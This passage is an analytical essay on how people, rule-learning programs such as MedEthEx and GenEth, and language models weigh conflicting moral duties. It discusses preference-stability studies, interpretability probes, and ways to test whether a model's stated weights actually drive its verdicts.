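A formula can predict someone's verdicts perfectly without resembling the way she reaches them. Suppose a doctor decides which of two patients should get a kidney by checking three things in order. She chooses the patient who has waited longer. If they have waited equally long, she chooses the one with children, and if that is also a tie, she chooses the healthier one. A formula that awards 4 points for the longer wait, 2 for having children and 1 for better health always produces the same choice, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together.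 A psychologist who saw only her verdicts might wrongly report that she counts waiting time twice as much as children, when she never weighs one against the other.

This matters in a tree because a copy can pass on only what she can put into words. If the person at the root asks the doctor's copy how much waiting time counts, an accurate reply would describe the checklist and give no number. A copy who doesn't know how she decides may still give a number, and the person at the root can't tell whether she is describing how she decides or guessing.

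### Reasons that follow the verdict

In both the checklist and the formula, the considerations stay the same while a person decides. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in 2016 that the considerations often change. On their account, someone facing a dilemma adjusts her beliefs about the facts, the duties and the people involved until they fit together, and she reaches a verdict in the process. The seriousness of the promise affects her verdict, and the verdict she is forming also affects how serious the promise seems. Such changes are called coherence shifts.

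Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon reported similar shifts in 1999. Participants rated several arguments in unrelated contexts, then judged a case in which a company sued an investor over a damaging message he had posted online. One argument was about whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. By the time they reached a verdict, participants had changed their ratings of the arguments to support it, even though many of the arguments were logically unrelated to each other.

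If the woman decides this way, a copy who considers only the promise will give it a different weight than the woman would when making up her mind. The copy's report may be better, because she has never heard of the cyclist and so has no reason to exaggerate the promise's importance to justify leaving him.

But some shifts happen because the person has learned something. The frightened cyclist may make the woman realise how much it helps to have someone nearby, and that her promise was mainly about this. The isolated copy couldn't have learned that from the words of the promise. The woman could measure how much her reasons shift in weight by having one copy rate the promise before hearing about the cyclist and another rate it after reaching a verdict. If the ratings were far apart, she would know not to treat the first as the weight that decided the matter.

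### The same patients on different days

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They held up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six of the choices, shuffling the details so that people would be less likely to notice. In one repeated choice, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years of life, had waited three years and had no dependents.

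Participants were almost evenly divided about these two patients, and each departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. They did so 1% of the time or less on choices where nearly everyone agreed. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They changed their answers most often when the two patients had similar scores under a formula fitted to their own answers. Someone with fixed weights who made small random errors would do the same, since a small error can reverse only a close decision. So the repeated choices are clear evidence of noise, but not of changing weights.

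In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave 404 people similar choices in three to five sessions, repeating some of the choices. On average, people changed their answers to repeated choices between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a separate formula to each session. The formulas agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, and the weights in the formulas changed a great deal for some participants.

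However, fitted weights can change even when the person's own weights stay the same. Each formula is fitted to only sixty answers, so it depends partly on which patients happened to come up. Boerstler and colleagues had measured this problem by simulating participants who followed a strict checklist, like the doctor's, without error. In their larger study, formulas fitted to different sessions of these simulated participants gave different answers for 11% of all possible choices. For real participants the figure was 17%, so more than half of their apparent inconsistency may come from the fitting.

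Some of the remaining change may be genuine. In the 2025 study, some people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what they really thought, and that it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. Anyone training a model on these choices has to decide whether it should learn the earlier answers or the later ones.

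A vote among copies of the woman would remove much of the noise, but copies made on Monday would all weigh the values as she did that day. If she weighs them differently by Friday, a new panel of copies may vote the other way.

### Weighing aloud

People can explain some of how they weigh moral values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the public while they made decisions about kidney allocation. Half used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum would miss. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Several ignored small differences.

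Rules like these work well in a tree of subquestions. One copy can check whether a patient has waited five years without knowing anything else about the case, and another can follow the rule without sharing the intuition behind it. Other explanations are harder to use. One participant placed "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives", which shows which life they favored but not by how much, and the next copy would need to know how much to decide a close case.

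Being interviewed may also change what people think. Four of the twenty interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Explaining a choice may have helped them see it more clearly, or drawn them towards the reasons that were easiest to state. An interviewer also cannot be sure that the rule someone describes is the one that produced their choice.

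For some purposes, a written rule needn't describe how the woman's mind actually works. She could ask a copy to write down her rule for weighing promises against injuries, have someone else apply it to fifty new dilemmas, and compare the results with the copy's own verdicts. If they matched, the rule would be good enough to use in similar cases. Where they didn't match, the copy would have been using something she hadn't managed to write down, so whoever weighs dilemmas of that kind has to see the whole case.

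## Machines taught to weigh duties

A program can collect people's verdicts on dilemmas, find a rule that fits them, and apply the rule to new cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built two such programs based on Ross's theory. A language model can also give a verdict when duties conflict, but without anyone finding a rule first.

### A rule for patients who refuse treatment

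Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, an early program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimates how pleasant an act would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that is. The program multiplies each estimate by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the likelihood, and adds the results. This step is about as easy as combining the answers in the starred sum. But utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, so the researchers turned to Ross. They liked his list of duties but objected that, without a procedure for resolving conflicts between them, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

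Their next program, MedEthEx, covers a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment a health worker recommended, and the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy, which isn't on Ross's list. An ethicist scores each act on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the greatest fulfilment, and decides which act is right.

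MedEthEx trained on four cases. The verdicts on them came from the project's ethicist and from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| The patient's refusal | Trying again | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
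| He refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| He has incurable cancer and refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is cured | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| He refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

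The program subtracts the scores of the wrong act from those of the right one. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal is worse by 4 on both harm and benefit but better by 3 on autonomy, which gives (−4, −4, 3). Swapping the two acts gives (4, 4, −3), a preference that the rule must reject.

MedEthEx finds its rule by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces if-then rules. It starts with the rule that every act is preferable to every other, which accepts all four correct preferences but also all four reversed ones. It then raises the minimum difference required on one duty or another until the rule accepts no reversed preference. If this excludes a correct preference, the program adds another clause to cover it. The finished rule prefers one act to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

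- It does better on autonomy by at least 3.
- It does worse by at most 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It does better on harm by at least 1 and worse on autonomy by at most 2.
- It does better on benefit by at least 3 and worse on autonomy by at most 2.

The health worker should try again only if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and could cause either some harm or a large loss of benefit.

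There are eighteen possible cases, because a refusal can threaten no harm, some or a lot, can cost the patient no benefit, some or a lot, and can be fully autonomous or not. The rule gave the ethicists' answer in all fourteen cases that weren't used to train it. This is a modest result, because twelve of the fourteen follow from the training verdicts by common sense. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which covers eight cases. Three more follow from the cancer case and one from the virus case. In the other two, a refusal that isn't fully autonomous threatens harm but costs the patient no benefit, and the rule correctly treated the harm as sufficient reason to try again.

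### Why fixed weights fail and a sum still works

Anderson and colleagues chose if-then rules partly because they found that giving each duty a fixed weight wasn't enough. Two of the training cases show why. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic and the cancer treatment then require

3a > 4h + 4b,

2a < 2h + 2b.

The first line implies that *a* is more than 1.33 times the sum of *h* and *b*, while the second implies that it is less than that sum, so no positive weights can satisfy both.

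But the trouble comes from the scores, and the duties can still be weighed by adding points. Suppose trying again gets 4 points if the refusal threatens some harm or 8 if it threatens severe harm, plus 2 points for some loss of benefit or 4 for a large one. Accepting the refusal gets 3 points if it isn't fully autonomous and 13 if it is. The act with more points is then the right one in all eighteen cases. The original scores put a fully autonomous refusal only one step above a partly autonomous one, but the ethicists judged the cases as if that step were enormous.

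With these points, a fully autonomous refusal always wins, because everything against it adds up to at most 12. Ross rejected strict priorities like this in general, though this one is plausible when only the patient is at risk. Suppose the man with the infection could pass it on to his children. The three scores don't account for the children, so someone would have to add another duty or a higher level of harm, then decide whether the man's autonomy still comes first.

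### What the ethicists had already decided

Anderson and colleagues conclude that conflicts of duty can have a decision procedure, at least in a narrow field. This doesn't refute Ross, because he denied that there were general rules for comparing the stringency of duties, and their rule covers only one kind of medical decision. He also allowed rough tendencies, and MedEthEx's results match one of them, that avoiding harm counts for more than doing good. The researchers also call his theory inconsistent because one duty can imply that an act is right while another implies that it is wrong, but here they confuse prima facie duties with overall duty.

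The rule also depends on judgments people had already made about whole cases. J. N. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote the Andersons as saying that ethicists' intuitions supplied both the scores and the preferred acts. In the antibiotic case, the ethicists had already weighed a man's life against his autonomy, and the program records the result.

Assigning the scores also involves some weighing. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, pain, irrational fears and values that are likely to change. The man who thinks he is cured fails this test, while the man who refuses the antibiotic passes it, although many doctors would regard his belief as irrational. Whoever applies the test has to decide how much understanding is enough, and in a case of life and death she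 may be tempted to choose the threshold that gives the answer she wants.

Even so, the rule divides the question for anyone who uses it later. A nurse has to judge how much harm could come from a patient's refusal, how much benefit he would lose, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous, but she no longer has to weigh his life against his freedom to refuse. These questions are narrower, and different people could answer them. The nurse's task is easier because the ethicists did the weighing in advance for a kind of case that comes up often.

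The Andersons also reused the rule in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. If the patient refuses, the scores for harm and lost benefit rise as the hours pass, until the rule favours alerting whoever is in charge of the patient's care. This approach assumes that alerting someone is morally similar to trying again to persuade the patient. Some patients would mind an alert much more, and the rule doesn't account for this unless someone lowers the autonomy score.

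### Adding duties one case at a time

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a more general program that starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case and names the features that matter, and GenEth adds a duty to increase or reduce each one. If she later gives two cases the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. She must either name another feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores.

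The woman's dilemma shows how much this leaves to the ethicist. Suppose the ethicist scores a casual promise 1 and a solemn one 2, a grazed knee 1 and a severed artery 2. An act that fulfils a duty gets that duty's score, and an act that doesn't gets the negative of it. She enters two easy verdicts: help the bleeding cyclist instead of going for coffee, and go to the hospital instead of treating the grazed knee. One rule that fits both is to prefer an act if it falls short of the alternative by less than 4 on each duty.

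Now she enters the solemn promise and the broken wrist. If she scores the wrist 1, like the knee, the rule favours the hospital. If she scores it 2, like the artery, each act falls short of the other by 4 on one duty, so the rule favours neither. The rule also gives no verdict on the solemn promise and the severed artery, which is an easy case. She could add a verdict for that case, and GenEth would then learn that a severed artery outweighs a solemn promise. But if the wrist has the same score as the artery, the new rule will apply to the wrist too, unless she has already decided that it shouldn't.

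GenEth's published rule for assisted driving has a worse problem, because it can rank each of two acts above the other. The rule, derived from six cases, covers when a car should take control from its driver. Under one clause, the act that keeps the car in its lane better is preferable, whatever else is at stake. Under another, the same is true of the act that better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver starts to cross the line to avoid a child, and the car could take control and hold its lane. The rule ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone under the lane clause, and the reverse under the harm clause. The program could at best treat the two acts as equal. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the rule. An ethicist could easily correct the mistake by adding this case, but only because she already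 knows that the child matters more than the lane.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth on 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program. No more than two ethicists disagreed with it on any question. However, 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had trained on, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. Without that ethicist, 95 of 112 answers (85%) agreed. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson remark that a machine is less likely to handle such sensitive decisions anyway.

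The test is reasonable evidence that the rules summarise what many ethicists think about fairly clear cases. It can't show that the rules are right where ethicists disagree, and the Andersons don't want machines to decide those cases at all. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice. For example, when a car gives the child and the lane equal weight, there is no time to consult more ethicists.

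### An attempt to do without ethicists' intuitions

Hooker and Kim have two other objections. One is that intuitions are unreliable, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's. Their support for the claim about ethicists is indirect, as they admit in a footnote, because the research they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs.

Their other objection concerns the number of people affected. In their example, a company sends an innocent manager to prison to protect its share price, which benefits ten thousand people by one unit each. They argue that the manager's autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh this, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up fixed scores, but it is weaker against if-then rules, which can let one duty win by a certain margin whatever the others are.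 In MedEthEx, for example, no amount of benefit outweighs a fully autonomous refusal. But Anderson and colleagues also combine the number of people affected with the intensity and duration of the effect into a single score, so somebody would still have to decide what ten thousand small gains add up to.

Hooker and Kim would rather derive rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. An act passes if the agent can reasonably believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Lying for convenience fails, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone told them. The test can explain why some acts are wrong without weighing duties, but it doesn't help the woman at the roadside. If everyone with a solemn promise stopped to splint a broken wrist, accidents would still be rare enough for promises to be worth making. If everyone kept the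 promise and left the wrist to the ambulance crew, promises and first aid would both survive. Both acts pass, so she would need another way to choose between them.

### Language models and ready-made dilemmas

Developers can instruct a language model to weigh duties by listing its priorities, forbidding a few acts outright, and telling it to weigh everything else as a whole. The prohibitions work like MedEthEx's clause on fully autonomous refusals, since nothing can outweigh them. For everything else, the model, like Ross's agent, has a list of considerations and must make a judgment. The instructions don't specify how much each consideration counts against the others, so two models could both follow them and still disagree about the broken wrist. Training on people's verdicts may supply the missing weights without anyone having to write them down, as distillation does in an amplification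 tree.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test the parts of a moral judgment separately. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a story, give them weights that add up to 100, explain why each matters, reach an overall judgment, and name any missing information. Members of the public did the same. Nearly six hundred other people then compared pairs of answers without an answer key and chose the better one for each part of the task.

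On twelve dilemmas from earlier studies, every model did at least as well as the human answers on every part of the task. The second experiment used twelve new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and contained fewer moral cues in their language. Several models did worse than the public on these stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results imply that it would win about 53% of comparisons with a human answer for identifying features in the old dilemmas, but 41% in the new stories. For weighing the features, the figure fell from 54% to 42%. Neither the models nor professional philosophers did significantly better or worse than the public at reaching an overall judgment about the new stories. The philosophers were no better than the public at the other parts of the task either.

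Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made dilemmas make a model's task much easier, because whoever wrote them has already selected what matters. This is a serious concern for the woman's tree, where recognising the duties seemed to be the easy part. "A solemn promise against a broken wrist" is a ready-made dilemma. In real life, the copy might be reading two pages about a wet afternoon, and would have to notice one sentence in which the woman told her friend she would be there.

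But the experiments can't show which part of a judgment is hardest for a model. In the second experiment, each model weighed the features it had found itself. If it missed the promise, its weights would have looked bad too, however well it weighed the rest. Kilov and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest giving every system the same features before each later step. The stories, the human answers and the judges all differed between the two experiments, so features hidden among details may not explain the whole change. The judges also didn't agree very strongly. On average, about 73% of them sided with the majority on a comparison, compared with about 64% if eight people choose at random.

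The models were also from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be much better at finding what matters in a long story. The gap between finding considerations and weighing them would still be worth testing, since a stronger model could improve at only one of the two.

### Looking for two values inside a dilemma

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took another approach in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looking inside small models to study how they represent six moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to answer questions.

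A language model processes text in layers, and each layer of the main model in this study turns every word or part of a word into a list of 2,048 numbers. Reblitz-Richardson averaged these lists over each text, then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell sentences about one value from similar neutral sentences. The probe's weights form a direction that represents the value. The six directions overlapped only slightly, so the model distinguishes values such as care and authority from each other, and doesn't just detect that a text is about morality.

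He then trained probes on dilemmas. For each of the fifteen pairs of values, he had Claude Sonnet 4.6, another language model, write twenty scenarios in which the two values conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. Again, each probe learned to tell the dilemmas apart from neutral text.

If a dilemma about care and authority were only a combination of those two values, its direction would lie in the plane that contains their directions. The study measures how close the dilemma's direction is to that plane by the squared length of its projection onto the plane. Each dilemma direction has length 1, so the result is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

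| What the dilemma direction is compared with | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own two values | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| Pairs of values that aren't in the dilemma | 0.044 | 0.039 |

A random direction would score about 0.001. The comparison with other values is fairer, because all the moral directions overlap a little. By that standard, the dilemmas contain their own two values clearly but weakly. The averages in the last column are more reliable, because picking the best layer for each dilemma raises the score. A larger model and one with a different design gave similar results. Dilemmas that shared a value were also more alike than those that didn't.

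The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral text 94% of the time at their best layer. But each type of dilemma had only about four test examples, so this shows little more than that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart. The problem with the low scores in the table is that each dilemma direction comes from just sixteen pairs of texts. Each direction has 2,048 numbers to fit, so much of it may depend on the particular texts used.

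Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% or so represents the conflict itself, including the tension between the two values. The model would then represent the promise and the wrist together as something more than two separate considerations. He also notes a less interesting explanation, that a probe may pick up a difference in style, since the dilemmas are little stories and the texts about single values are plain statements.

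Another of his results makes the duller explanation more likely. He estimated the directions for the six values again from a separate set of short moral scenarios, using the larger model and a simpler method. The new direction for each value had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the old one, which when squared gives a score between 0.005 and 0.044 on the scale in the table. The second set had only five scenarios per value, so poor agreement is not surprising. Still, a dilemma's score of 0.118 against its two values can't be good evidence that it is mostly something new if the same value scores even lower against itself.

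In the study, the models were also never asked what anyone should do. A probe shows that a model's internal numbers differ between dilemmas and neutral text, but not that the model uses the difference to reach a verdict, or how much each value counts. Even a clean result wouldn't have settled how the model weighs duties, because a model could represent care and authority separately and then combine them in one indivisible step, or represent the conflict as a whole and still give each value a fixed weight.

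### Whether the listed reasons produced the verdict

When MedEthEx recommends accepting a refusal, the clause that applied is the actual reason for the recommendation. GenEth's answers also come directly from its clauses, and it can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. Neither program can explain why the ethicists decided those cases as they did.

A language model's explanation doesn't have this guarantee. Every model in the study by Kilov and colleagues produced weights that added up to 100, but this shows only that the models could follow the instruction. The researchers didn't examine whether the weights had anything to do with the verdicts. A model that would have recommended the hospital anyway might write "promise 60, injury 40" because people who recommend the hospital tend to write something like that. Kilov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues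 in which rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed some models' verdicts. Those models are long out of date, but a list of considerations could look equally sensible before and after such a reversal.

The order of the answer also matters, because the list can influence the verdict only if the model writes the list first or works through its contents in earlier reasoning. Even if the list comes first, the model might have given the same verdict without it.

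To test whether the weights affect the recommendation, a researcher could let the model write its weights for the promise and the wrist, swap the two numbers, and have it continue from there. If it still recommends the hospital, the weights probably had little effect. If the recommendation changes, the weights can influence it, though the model may only be staying consistent with what it seems to have written.

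A better test would use many cases. The researcher could vary the promise, the injury and the debt for the van's mirror one at a time, and check whether the same relative weights fit all the model's verdicts. If the weight of the promise relative to the injury changed with the size of the debt, the model wouldn't be treating the duties independently, even if it listed them separately. If the relative weights held steady, a weighted sum would predict the model's verdicts, as it predicts many people's. To find out whether the model computes such a sum, the researcher would also have to change its internal numbers, for example by weakening the direction for promises, and check that its verdicts shift by the amount the sum predicts.
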